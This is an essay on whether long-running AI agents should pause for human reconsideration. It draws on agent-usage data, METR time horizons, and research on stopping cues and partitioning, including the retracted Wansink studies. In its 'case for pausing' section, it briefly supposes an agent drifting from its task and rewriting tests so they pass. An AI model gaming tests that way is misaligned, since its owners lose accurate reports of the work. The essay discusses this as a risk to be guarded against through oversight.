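# Reflection points in long-running AI agent work: whether to pause for a human, and how

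## What is a reflection point, and why do long-running agents raise the question?

A reflection point is a planned pause in an AI agent's work, at which a person decides whether the work should continue, change or stop. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web, to act over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. A run is one continuous stretch of that work, from the instruction until the agent finishes or stops. When runs lasted a minute or two, there was little reason to plan pauses, because the person was usually still at the keyboard when the agent finished. Some runs now last for hours, and the person has turned to something else by then, so whoever builds or uses the agent has to decide whether it should pause along the way for someone to reconsider the work. Most of the behavioural evidence relevant to this choice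 comes from eating, spending, gambling and hospital work, and it only partly applies to agents.

Suppose a company's billing code, which calculates what each customer owes, depends on an ageing software library (ready-made code that other programs call). At eight in the morning, the engineer who owns the task tells an agent to move all the billing code to a newer library and get the tests passing again. The agent works for twelve hours while the owner spends the day on other things.

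### The loop

The agent in this example runs on a short cycle. Most agents share it, as Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, points out, from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw. The working definition in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is little more than a description of it: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Step by step:

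1. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the language model, sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies either with a tool call (a request in a fixed format, say to open the file that computes sales tax) or with a plain message.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record.
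4. The harness sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, usually because it has finished or has a question. It also ends when a person interrupts, something crashes, or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For example, in the tests behind *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents work on each task "up to a token and time limit".

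None of the four steps checks whether the task is still worth doing. Seven hours into the billing migration, the model receives the same goal as in the first minute, plus a much longer record, and picks a next step towards that goal. The agent pauses for reflection only if someone adds a pause. Developers can add one in the harness, which Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe as the layer that supplies an agent's constraints, feedback loops and control points. A few lines of code there can halt any run after four hours or fifty dollars. Developers can also train or instruct the model to stop and ask.

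Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake for an event such as a message or a timer, do one run, and go back to sleep. Each run ends, but the cycle repeats indefinitely, so there is no last step at which someone would naturally ask whether it should continue.

### Five kinds of pause

Agents already stop for people in several ways, and one of the things engineers call a checkpoint does not involve a person at all.

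| Pause | When it comes | What it asks of the person | In the billing migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Before one single action | Yes or no to that action | May the agent run this script, which alters the table of invoices? |
| Clarifying question | When the agent lacks a fact or a decision | The missing fact or decision | The two libraries round half-cents differently. Which way should invoices round? |
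| Plan review | Before the agent carries out its plan | A judgment of the proposed plan | Here are the sixty files, in the order in which the agent would change them. |
| Reflection point | At a planned moment during the run | Whether the run should continue, change or stop | Five hours in, twenty-five files are done. Is this migration still what the company wants? |
| Software checkpoint | Automatically, often after every step | Nothing | The harness saves its state, so a crash in hour nine does not send the work back to hour one. |

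The vocabulary doesn't help distinguish these. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" for any point at which execution pauses to obtain "human permission, clarification, or other input", which covers the first four rows of the table. The term may be adequate for a diagram of a software system, but it is less useful for deciding how often to interrupt a person, because the four requests need quite different amounts of thought.

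Permission prompts are the easiest to mistake for reconsideration. The owner of the billing code could judge four hundred commands correctly, one at a time, and never consider whether the migration should continue. Plan review does consider the whole task, but it happens at eight in the morning, before anyone knows about the half-cent problem that turns up at eleven.

Clarifying questions, like reflection points, come in the middle of a run, but they assume the task should continue. Drawing on daily practice, Hall (2026) notes in *Long-running coding agents* that a program displaying many agents side by side helps users find the one waiting for an answer but doesn't show whether that agent should still be working on the question. Usage data are consistent with this. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 completed Claude Code turns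 by the reason the agent stopped. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). The percentages are rough because a model did the sorting, but all five reasons concern how to proceed with the task rather than whether to continue it.

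Unlike the others, the software checkpoint doesn't involve a person. Prakash describes a modern form of it, durable execution, in which the system records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the steps it has already completed and rebuilds its state from the record. Checkpoints do make reflection points easier to use, though. An agent with a saved state can wait two days for an answer without losing its place, as the stock-ordering agent in Prakash's running example does while a manager considers a price. An owner can also have the work returned to how it was at noon, provided the state at noon was saved.

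### How long agents work now

One widely quoted measure of how far agents have come is METR's time horizon, and it is easy to misread. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success, *p*, against the human time, *t*:

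*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. This horizon is the task length *t*, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the formula gives a success rate of one half.

That number has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on that update, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. The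 models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment rather than a checkable answer.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase in task length is much easier for AI when going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

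METR explains on its own page that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. So a task that takes a person a working week may take an agent a day or less. If the billing agent works four times as fast as an engineer, its twelve hours cover some 48 hours of human work, roughly the task length at which even the best models succeed only about half the time. That comparison is loose, because METR does not count a job that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task, and a good part of a migration is file-by-file work.

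A 50% success rate is also too low a standard for invoices. METR (2026) says it does not offer a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at every length, with almost no faulty ones among them. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over 2 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An owner who hands over a job of that length may not know in advance which third it belongs to.

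Measured run lengths are much shorter than the horizons. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model of the time, but that figure refers to hours of human work, under ideal conditions with nobody interrupting.

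Those figures are old by now, and the longest runs have very probably become longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a single Codex run of 25 hours and Claude Code workflows that lasted several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A twelve-hour migration is still far longer than the typical run, but some agents already run for much longer.

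### The case for pausing, and the case against

An agent can drift from its goal. Over twelve hours, the record fills with error messages and half-finished fixes, and the agent tends to respond to the latest of these. An agent that set out to move the billing code may be rewriting tests by mid-afternoon to make them pass.

An agent can waste time and money, for instance by trying one repair after another on a test that fails for an unrelated reason. Anthropic sorted the reasons people gave for interrupting Claude Code and found that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

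Errors compound over a long run. If each step has a 99.5% chance of being right and nothing later corrects a mistake, the chance that 200 steps are all right is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. Agents do catch some of their own mistakes, so the true figure should be higher, but later work builds on the mistakes they miss. If the agent guesses wrong about half-cents at eleven, dozens of files may depend on that guess by evening. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, suspects that at least some of the people who report successful runs of hours or days are sincere but haven't noticed the failures. Gorman's evidence is mutation testing, in which a programmer plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. It usually reveals a high probability that the code is broken without its owners knowing. This is a sceptical practitioner's opinion rather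 than a controlled study, though the mechanism is plausible enough.

The goal can also change. At one o'clock the finance department may decide to buy a billing service from another company, which would make the migration pointless. People changed their requirements mid-task in 5% of the interruptions Anthropic counted, and those people were close enough to the work to interrupt it. Someone who is away all day has more time to change course and no particular occasion to tell the agent.

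One drawback of pausing is delay. If the agent stops at noon and the owner is in meetings until three, a twelve-hour run takes fifteen hours. If it stops overnight, it loses hours when it could have been working, and being able to work overnight was much of the reason for using an agent.

Pauses also burden the person supervising the agents. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone running three agents that each pause every two hours would get about a dozen questions in a working day, each about a job they had stopped thinking about.

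The last objection is that people may agree without looking. If "continue" is nearly always the right answer, people will soon give it automatically, and the company will have a record of human review when little review took place. Claude Code users already leave more of the smaller decisions to the agent as they gain experience. They let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions at first, and in over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic reads this as a shift to active monitoring and concludes that good oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters. That is a reasonable alternative to planned pauses for someone who is watching the agent work, but the owner of the billing code isn't watching it.

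## Do people stop sooner when they can see where a portion ends?

An empty bowl or the last page of a chapter is a stopping cue, a sign that one portion of an activity has ended. It gives people a moment to decide whether to go on. A twelve-hour agent run offers no such moment until it ends. The case for reflection points borrows two ideas from research on stopping cues: that people go on longer when a cue is missing, and that they stop sooner when someone adds one. The evidence is now fairly good on the first idea and weaker on the second. Both lines of research draw on the work of Brian Wansink, a food researcher who lost his research and teaching posts at Cornell University after an investigation found misconduct.

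### The bowl that refilled itself

In *Bottomless Bowls*, Wansink, Painter and North (2005) gave 54 people at a Midwestern American university a lunch of tomato soup. Four people sat at each table for 20 minutes and could eat as much as they liked. Two had normal 18-ounce bowls. The other two had bowls that looked the same, but a tube ran from the bottom of each through the table to a pot, and soup flowed in slowly as the person ate. The level in these bowls still fell, but much more slowly than in the normal ones. Participants generally thought the study was about whether the colour of a bowl affects taste.

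Diners with normal bowls ate 8.5 ounces on average, while those with refilling bowls ate 14.7 ounces, or 73% more. The two groups gave similar estimates of how much they had eaten (8.2 and 9.8 ounces, a gap that chance could easily produce) and reported feeling about equally full. Wansink and colleagues concluded that people judge how much they have eaten largely by looking at the bowl, and less by how full they feel.

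The refilling bowl mainly took away an accurate view of progress. People often retell the experiment as taking away the empty bowl, which isn't quite right, because nobody in either group was meant to reach the bottom. A server topped up the normal bowls, in full view, once they were down to a quarter full, which happened after a diner had eaten 13.5 ounces. The average diner with a normal bowl stopped well before that, with about half the soup left.

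### Doubts about the numbers

The paper's group sizes are hard to reconcile with its design. Every table had two bowls of each kind, so the groups should have been equal, and a 2005 press release from the University of Illinois News Bureau said that half of the 54 people ate from each kind. But the paper lists 23 people with normal bowls and 31 with refilling ones. The main statistical test gives F = 8.99, which matches the reported averages and spreads for groups of 23 and 31, whereas two groups of 27 would have given about 9.6, so the uneven split isn't just an error in one table. The paper doesn't explain how the groups became uneven.

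The guesses are also odd, though possible. Eleven people thought they had eaten more than 16 ounces, and only two of them had refilling bowls, so the other nine were among the 23 people with normal bowls. For that group's guesses to average 8.2 ounces, the remaining fourteen people must have guessed about three ounces or less on average.

A third problem is that part of the 73% difference may come from a comparison group that ate unusually little. In the experiment, people with normal 18-ounce bowls averaged 8.5 ounces. In a pilot study in a cafeteria, 61% of people finished a bowl of that size and another 28% ate about half, which works out to an average of at least 13 ounces. The settings differed, so the amounts need not match, but the refilling group's 14.7 ounces looks fairly ordinary compared with the pilot.

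The paper does pass one check that other work by Wansink failed. Tim van der Zee, one of the critics who examined that work, explains the check in Mare's *statistics reflux*. If two people each give a whole number from one to ten, their average can't be 3.85, and larger groups have impossible averages too. The soup paper gives only its ratings of hunger before the meal to two decimals, and these are 5.37 and 5.43. Those are possible averages for 30 and 23 people, and the test reported with them implies that one of the 54 answers was missing.

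Careless record-keeping and loose wording could explain all of these oddities. But the oddities are still a good reason not to rely on the 73% figure, even before considering what happened to the rest of Wansink's research.

### The retractions

In early 2017 the statistician Gelman (2017) wrote about 150 errors that critics had found in four of Wansink's papers. Cornell first responded, in a statement Gelman reprinted that April, that the errors were not scientific misconduct. According to Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*, three JAMA journals retracted six of Wansink's papers on 19 September 2018, bringing the total to 13. The next day Cornell announced that he had committed misconduct. The findings, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Cornell finds that food marketing researcher Brian Wansink committed misconduct*, included "misreporting of research data",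 problematic statistics and a failure to preserve results.

That November, a letter from Cornell's provost said a faculty committee had found, on the balance of the evidence, that Wansink had falsified data (Dahlberg, 2018, *Cornell finds laboratory head falsified data*). In a statement published in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes* (2018), Wansink conceded statistical mistakes and poor record-keeping but insisted that there had been no fraud and "no intentional misreporting".

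Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice* (2018) lists the six retracted papers. The closest to the subject of stopping cues is *Super Bowls*, a letter by Wansink and Cheney (2005), which said that people eat more when food comes in large serving bowls. The letter was retracted because Cornell had no original data to check the six studies against and could not vouch for them, according to FOX 5 NY's *Food research articles retracted by leading medical journal*, not because someone had shown the claim to be wrong.

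Neither the soup bowl paper, *Bottomless Bowls*, nor the later study of red potato chips was among the six. PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, marks *Super Bowls* as retracted. It lists no retraction for *Bottomless Bowls* or the chip study, and no expression of concern, a milder notice from a journal that a paper is in doubt.

A retraction removes a reason to believe a claim but gives no reason to believe the opposite. If the retracted paper was the only support for a finding, the question is as open as it was before the study. A researcher writing in The Conversation shortly after the JAMA retractions defended Wansink with this argument, adding that other teams had replicated many of the results. The writer's example was a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which doubling the size of a plate raised consumption by 40% on average when people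 served themselves. The article discloses that this analysis appeared in a journal issue that Wansink had helped to edit, and several other teams have found no effect of plate size. The general point still holds, so *Super Bowls* should be set aside and the question judged on the other evidence.

The soup study's lack of a retraction doesn't show much either. The JAMA journals acted after asking Cornell to evaluate those papers. The soup study dates from Wansink's time at the University of Illinois, and since Cornell withheld its full report, outsiders can't tell whether its committee looked at the soup data.

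### Running it again

The soup experiment's apparatus is feasible, though its awkwardness was part of why some sceptics wondered whether the experiment had taken place. Brunstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, built a bowl at the University of Bristol that a pump could secretly fill or drain. Only six people showed some awareness of the trick, and the researchers replaced them to reach a sample of 100 who showed none. A later experiment with a bowl of this kind, *Keeping Pace with Your Eating*, found that people given a small portion that looked large ate more slowly than people given a large portion that looked small. This is evidence from outside Wansink's group that people adjust their eating to what they see in the bowl.

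Almost twenty years after the original study, Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the table and repeated the experiment with 464 participants, reporting the results in *Visual cues and food intake*. They preregistered the study, which means they publicly fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. People with refilling bowls ate 32% more soup than people with normal ones. The effect size d, which is the difference between the two group averages measured in standard deviations, was 0.45, compared with 0.84 in 2005. At that size, a random diner with a refilling bowl would eat more than a random diner with a normal one about 62% of the time, compared with about 72% in the original result.

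The effect is about half as large as in Wansink's 2005 study, but the two results don't contradict each other. The 2005 study had only 54 diners, so its result was compatible with any d from about 0.3 to 1.4.

The diners in the new study again reported being no fuller with the refilling bowls. In 2024, people with refilling bowls who said they had monitored their eating carefully ate slightly more, whereas the 2005 study found no clear relation between the two. The correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and Lopez and colleagues warn against reading much into it because they had not preregistered that analysis.

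The team excluded another 168 people, more than a quarter of all participants, because they had seen the tube, moved a bowl, noticed the refilling or heard of the 2005 study, or had sat with someone who had. This raises a question about the original paper, which doesn't mention excluding anybody. The result doesn't depend on the exclusions, since d was 0.47 with those people included. The team also found errors in its own first dataset, recalculated the amounts and had two assistants re-enter a random quarter of the paper records. The assistants' versions differed in only 1.1% of cases.

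FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication so far and counts it as a success. It is only one careful study, but it is far better support than the original and doesn't depend on Wansink's data.

### Red chips and printed stripes

An agent's designer can rarely do anything about missing cues except add some. Two lines of research tried that with snacks, and they disagree.

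In *Red potato chips*, Geier, Wansink and Rozin (2012) gave 98 American undergraduates tubes of potato chips to eat during a film. Some tubes held only ordinary chips. In others, every seventh or fourteenth chip was reddish in the first study, and every fifth or tenth in the second. Students with the red chips ate less than half as much as the others, averaged over the two intervals, and the choice of interval made no significant difference. They also estimated much more accurately how many chips they had eaten.

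The paper suggests that a red chip might draw attention to how much one is eating, make a normal portion seem small, or interrupt automatic eating with a pause. The third explanation would be the most encouraging for reflection points. But the only direct evidence is that people estimated more accurately how much they had eaten, which favours the first. Someone could likewise track an agent's hours more accurately without the agent ever pausing.

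A halving is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, and there are reasons to distrust it. The two studies had three groups each, so the 98 students averaged about 16 per group. With groups that small, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect. The soup effect was half as large in a bigger sample. Wansink is also an author of the paper, which is another reason for caution, although PubMed shows no retraction.

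The two larger trials come from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute. Robertson, Lavin and Lunn (2021), in *Can Visual Cues to Portion Size Reduce the Number of Portions Consumed?*, printed dashed white lines on snack packaging to show where each serving ended. They preregistered both trials, and the participants didn't know anyone was measuring what they ate.

In the first trial, 253 people who had come for an unrelated study accepted a 40-gram can of potato chips, which held two servings. Those whose cans had stripes ate an average of 19.9 grams, 7% less than the others' 21.3 grams. The preregistered test found no significant effect (p = 0.25, one-tailed, meaning chance alone would produce a reduction at least this large about a quarter of the time). The data don't rule out a small reduction, but a halving is very unlikely.

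Most people ate either the whole can or none of it. Robertson and colleagues suspect that people treated the can as one portion, regardless of where the printed stripes marked a portion's end.

The second trial used a bigger pack and took place in people's homes. The researchers sent out packs of chocolate finger biscuits, each holding about eight servings, and a few days later asked by text message for a photograph of what was left. This time they also printed the stripes on the wrapping of the inner tray, right beside the biscuits. Among 674 households, the stripes again had no significant overall effect (p = 0.23, one-tailed).

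Some subgroups did seem to respond. In the first trial, a third fewer men ate more than one serving with the stripes, while women ate slightly more, though not significantly. In the second trial, 26% fewer households ate more than the recommended amount where a woman had received the parcel, but the stripes made no difference where a man had received it. Households with children were also more likely to leave a striped pack unopened (30% compared with 17%), but once they had opened it, the stripes did not affect how much they ate.

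The headline of ESRI's press release, *Portion size markings on snack packaging influence how much people eat*, is stronger than the trials justify. The release leads with men eating fewer crisps and women eating fewer biscuits, but doesn't mention that neither trial found a significant overall effect. The researchers also knew only who received the biscuits, not who ate them. They had not predicted any of the subgroup effects, and in the first trial they checked four characteristics (gender, education, employment and age). Four checks at the usual 5% threshold have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one false positive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that stripes restrain whichever group likes the snack most, men with crisps and women with chocolate. That idea is reasonable to test in a new trial, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

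### From snacks to agents

Research on portion sizes, much of it unconnected with Wansink, also suggests that people eat for longer when the end of a portion is further off. Robertson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which doubling a portion raised the amount eaten by around 35%, close to the 32% in the soup replication. They also describe an American experiment that offered the same people a larger bag of potato chips at each of five sessions, and people ate more each time. Among the men, 88% finished a 42-gram bag and 46% finished an 85-gram bag. This is consistent with the soup finding, although a bigger bag also suggests that eating more is normal, in addition to postponing the cue to stop.

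Supporters of planned pauses can therefore reasonably say that long runs remove a cue people use. It is less clear how strongly this applies to an agent's owner. The diners were eating the food themselves, and their bodies gave them at least some signal of how much they had eaten. The owner of the billing code isn't doing the migration and gets no such signal as the hours pass. An outside cue could matter more to the owner than to the diners, or it could be irrelevant because the owner isn't absorbed in an activity that it might interrupt. The experiments described here don't show which is true.

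The soup and snack studies measured how much people ate, and the snack researchers wanted them to eat less. But a company wants the owner of a migration to stop a bad run and continue a good one, and none of these experiments tested whether cues help people tell the two apart.

A visible marker may not be enough to make people stop sooner. The stripes did make people more likely to notice serving information. 35% of people with striped cans remembered seeing it, compared with 7% of the others, and in the biscuit trial the figures were 49% and 14%. But people who noticed the stripes on the cans ate no less than people who didn't. Few people understood the stripes either. Only 9% in the first trial and 15% in the second knew that manufacturers choose the serving size themselves.

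A line in the billing agent's log that reads "five hours elapsed" is much like a printed stripe. The owner may not see it, may not know why five hours matters, and can ignore it by doing nothing. A reflection point that holds the work until someone answers is stronger than a stripe or a red chip. It is more like wrapping each portion separately, because continuing takes a deliberate act.

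## Does dividing something into parts make people use less of it?

Wrapping portions separately is an example of partitioning, which means dividing a resource into smaller units so that people must decide whether to start each one. The owner of the billing code could partition the migration by approving the agent's work three hours at a time. The idea that partitioning makes people more careful comes mainly from four experiments by marketing researchers Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman, published in *The Effect of Partitions on Controlling Consumption* (2008). Other teams have since found that people often use less of something when it comes in parts, but that some people use more.

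### A small cost that draws attention

Cheema and Soman's proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. People decide once whether to start, and then carry on without deciding again. Cheema's example, in a press release on Newswise, is that nobody asks before each potato chip whether to have another.
2. A partition adds a small cost, such as the effort of opening a second pack.
3. The cost interrupts the automatic behaviour and draws attention to how much the person is using.
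4. Someone who already wants to hold back now has a chance to do so. Someone who doesn't opens the next pack.

In the first study, 22 female students each got a box of six chocolates to finish within a week, and in half the boxes each chocolate was wrapped in foil. *The Effect of Downsizing Packages of Energy-Dense, Nutrient-Poor Snacks and Drinks* (Liu, Tam and Rangan, 2021), a review of 47 package-size studies, reports that in the first two days the women with wrapped chocolates ate 45 of their 66, while the others ate 60 of theirs. The difference came entirely from women who were averse to overeating, so this study's evidence that partitions help people who want restraint comes from only a handful of students. Because everyone had to finish the box, the wrappers could change only how fast they ate.

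In the second study, participants received tickets for gambles in one, four or ten sealed envelopes. Those with ten gambled least, according to the summary in *Don't Break the $100 Bill*, a later paper about banknotes. Cheema said in the press release that gambling fell by up to half. The release describes the stake as $100 in pretend cash.

The third study tested whether partitioning draws people's attention to how much they use. People whose supply was partitioned remembered more accurately how much they had used, and they took longer to decide. As with the chocolates, partitioning had a smaller effect when people weren't trying to limit their use. The longer decision times are more direct evidence that people paused to think than the results of the red chip studies.

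The fourth study tested whether the effect wears off. Fifty-four students had access to cookies that were unwrapped, wrapped in white wax paper or wrapped in different colours. The students with coloured wrappers ate more slowly, but those with white wrappers ate as fast as those with none. Opening a coloured wrapper takes no more effort than opening a white one, so effort alone can't explain the result. Cheema and Soman attribute it to habituation, in which people stop noticing identical wrappers until a change of colour renews their attention. The six foil-wrapped chocolates may have been too few for people to get used to the wrappers.

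The press release also mentions a box of 24 cookies that lasted 24 days when the cookies were individually wrapped and six days when they weren't. This result matches neither of the two food experiments as Liu and colleagues describe them, so it is safer not to rely on it.

In WashU's version of the release, *Control the urge to splurge* (2008), Cheema himself warned that people may lose count of small snack packs sold as "guilt-free" and eat more than they would from ordinary ones.

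### When small packs make people eat more

Two other teams reported in the same year that small packs can lead people who are watching their weight to eat more, although Cheema and Soman would expect small packs to help these people in particular.

In the Netherlands, Coelho Do Vale, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2008), in *Flying under the radar*, had 140 students watch commercials and part of an episode of *Friends* next to a big bowl of packaged potato chips. The bowl held either nine 45-gram bags or two 200-gram bags, about the same total amount. To bring concerns about weight to mind, the researchers first had some of the students answer questions about their bodies and stand on scales in front of a large mirror.

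| | Small bags | Large bags |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder about weight | 74% opened a bag and ate 53 g on average | 53% opened a bag and ate 64 g on average |
| Reminder about weight | 59% opened a bag and ate 46 g on average | 26% opened a bag and ate 24 g on average |

The reminded students, including those who ate nothing, ate an average of about 27 grams from small bags and 6 grams from large ones. Only ten of them opened a large bag, so the 24-gram figure is uncertain, but the difference in how many students opened a bag is substantial. Those ten also reported deliberating more before opening a bag than the people who ate in any other group. Coelho Do Vale and colleagues conclude that a large bag triggers a conflict between temptation and the wish to eat less, while a small bag isn't tempting enough to do so.

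Both kinds of bag were sealed, so everyone had to decide whether to open one, but how serious the decision seemed depended on the kind of bag. Similarly, approving another twenty minutes of an agent's work may seem too trivial to think about, even for the thirtieth time.

*The effects of reduced food size and package size* (Scott, Nowlis and colleagues, 2008) compared one 200-calorie pack of ordinary M&M's with four 50-calorie packs of miniature ones. It concluded overall that restrained eaters, people who habitually try to limit what they eat, took in more calories from the small packs, while other people took in fewer. The individual experiments were less consistent. In one with 343 students, unrestrained eaters ate 38% less from the small packs, but the restrained eaters' 12% increase could have been chance. An experiment with cookies found no effect from the packs. The small packs also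 held smaller sweets, so it is hard to say whether the size of the packs or of the sweets mattered.

An Australian replication is cleaner because the sweets stayed the same size. In *The partitioning paradox*, Holden and Zlatevska (2015) gave 108 students 200 grams of M&M's in either one pack or four. Students who had just answered questions about their bodies and weight ate about 18 grams when given one pack and 47 grams when given four. Students who answered those questions only afterwards showed no difference. The pattern was less clear when the researchers sorted people by their usual concern about dieting instead of prompting it. In a meta-analysis of the available experiments, Holden and Zlatevska also found that diet-conscious people ate more from several small packs, a medium-sized effect, while other people ate less by about the same margin.

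The second half of that result is also hard to reconcile with Cheema and Soman's explanation. If partitions work by giving people a chance to exercise restraint, they should have little effect on people who don't want to restrain themselves.

*Weight status moderates the relationship between package size and food intake* (Haire and Raynor, 2014) does not fit the paradox. Haire and Raynor gave 64 students mini-pretzels in either two large bags or 22 single-serving ones. Overweight participants ate 48% less from the single servings, and whether people were restrained eaters made no difference.

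### What could reconcile the results

One possible explanation is unit bias, the tendency to treat one unit as the right amount, whatever its size. *Why Segmented Food Portions Appear Larger* (Chandon, Indaburu and Langlois, 2026) recounts a well-known field experiment in which people took 41% less pretzel by weight from a bowl in a lobby on days when the pretzels had been cut in half.

Unit bias fits the Dutch chip results quite well. Among students who opened a bag, those with large bags ate an average of either 64 or 24 grams, depending on whether they had thought about their weight. Those with small bags ate 53 or 46 grams, much closer to the 45 grams in one bag, and 26 of these 45 students ate exactly one bag. The small bags may have led everyone to eat closer to the same amount, so that some people ate less than they otherwise would have and others ate more. Most people would eat more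 than one chocolate, so wrapping each one could only slow them down.

This can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues list several experiments by Argo and White (2012), including one in which people were given gumdrops either loose or in 17-gram packs. Women who were unhappy with their appearance ate about 17 grams of loose gumdrops but about 39 grams of packaged ones, which is more than two packs. In another of these experiments, such women ate more from small packs when told that the packs were low in calories. This suggests that people who expect small packs to limit their eating may feel reassured and stop limiting it themselves. The Dutch team found that students do expect multipacks to help. When asked why they might choose a multipack of chips over a single large bag, students gave 32 reasons related to controlling how much they ate, compared with one such reason for choosing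 the large bag.

People don't always keep to one unit either. In *The Effect of Portion Size and Unit Size on Food Intake* (2015), Kerameas, Vartanian and colleagues served 87 women either one large cookie or three small ones of the same total weight, with more cookies within reach. Only a quarter ate exactly one cookie. The women given small cookies still ate about 24% less than those given a large one, and thought a smaller amount was appropriate (54 grams compared with 77). In a second experiment, the researchers put the pieces on separate plates, and people again ate less than from a single unit. Dividing food can change how much people think is normal, even when there is no wrapper to open. This would explain why people who aren't dieting also eat less from small packs.

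Dividing the billing migration into three-hour stretches could lead some owners to check it less, through either unit bias or reassurance. An owner who would have looked at the work after forty minutes may wait for the pause, either because three hours has become the normal amount or because the pauses seem to make checking unnecessary. An owner who wouldn't have looked until evening has more to gain from the pauses. These predictions are extrapolated from research on snacks, but they are worth testing because pauses meant to increase oversight could reduce it among the most attentive people.

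### Savings envelopes and soft drinks

The most important test outside laboratory experiments with snacks took place at a construction project in rural India. Soman and Cheema, in *Earmarking and Partitioning* (2011), followed the households of 146 labourers who each earned 670 rupees a week, about $15.50, and had been saving less than 1% of it. Every Saturday for 14 weeks, a social worker sealed either 40 or 80 rupees of the wages as savings, in one envelope for some households and two for others. The households could open the envelopes whenever they needed to. Those with two envelopes saved 414 rupees on average, compared with 241 for those with one.

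The second envelope gave households another place to stop once they had started spending their savings. Households in both groups were about equally likely to open at least one envelope in a given week, but those with two often left the other sealed. When the target was 80 rupees, they kept both envelopes sealed in only 15% of weeks, but kept at least one sealed in 60%. They may have stopped after the first envelope because it had already covered their most urgent need.

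With a single envelope, households with the 80-rupee target saved 211 rupees, less than the 269 rupees saved by those with the 40-rupee target. Soman and Cheema suggest that people spend more freely once they have broken a rule, and a fuller envelope gave them more to spend. With two envelopes, the higher target led to more saving. *Don't Break the $100 Bill* reports a similar pattern in a hypothetical shopping trip. People said they were less likely to buy a DVD if it meant breaking a $100 note than if they had to break the note anyway to pay for a prescription.

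The savings experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the effect of partitions always fades. The share of households opening an envelope fell from 79% to 64% over the three months, whereas we would expect a rise if households were getting used to the envelopes. A weekly envelope may be easier to keep noticing than a wrapper on every cookie. Soman and Cheema still warn that the effect could wear off over a longer period.

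The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The reported test implies a difference of nearly three standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the soup replication. The households were very similar in work, pay and family size, which would make the differences between them small, but three standard deviations is still remarkable. The researchers also assigned households to conditions in geographic and social clusters, so that people in different conditions wouldn't discuss the study with each other, but analysed them as independent cases. If one neighbourhood had a better month than another by chance, that difference could look like an effect of the envelopes.

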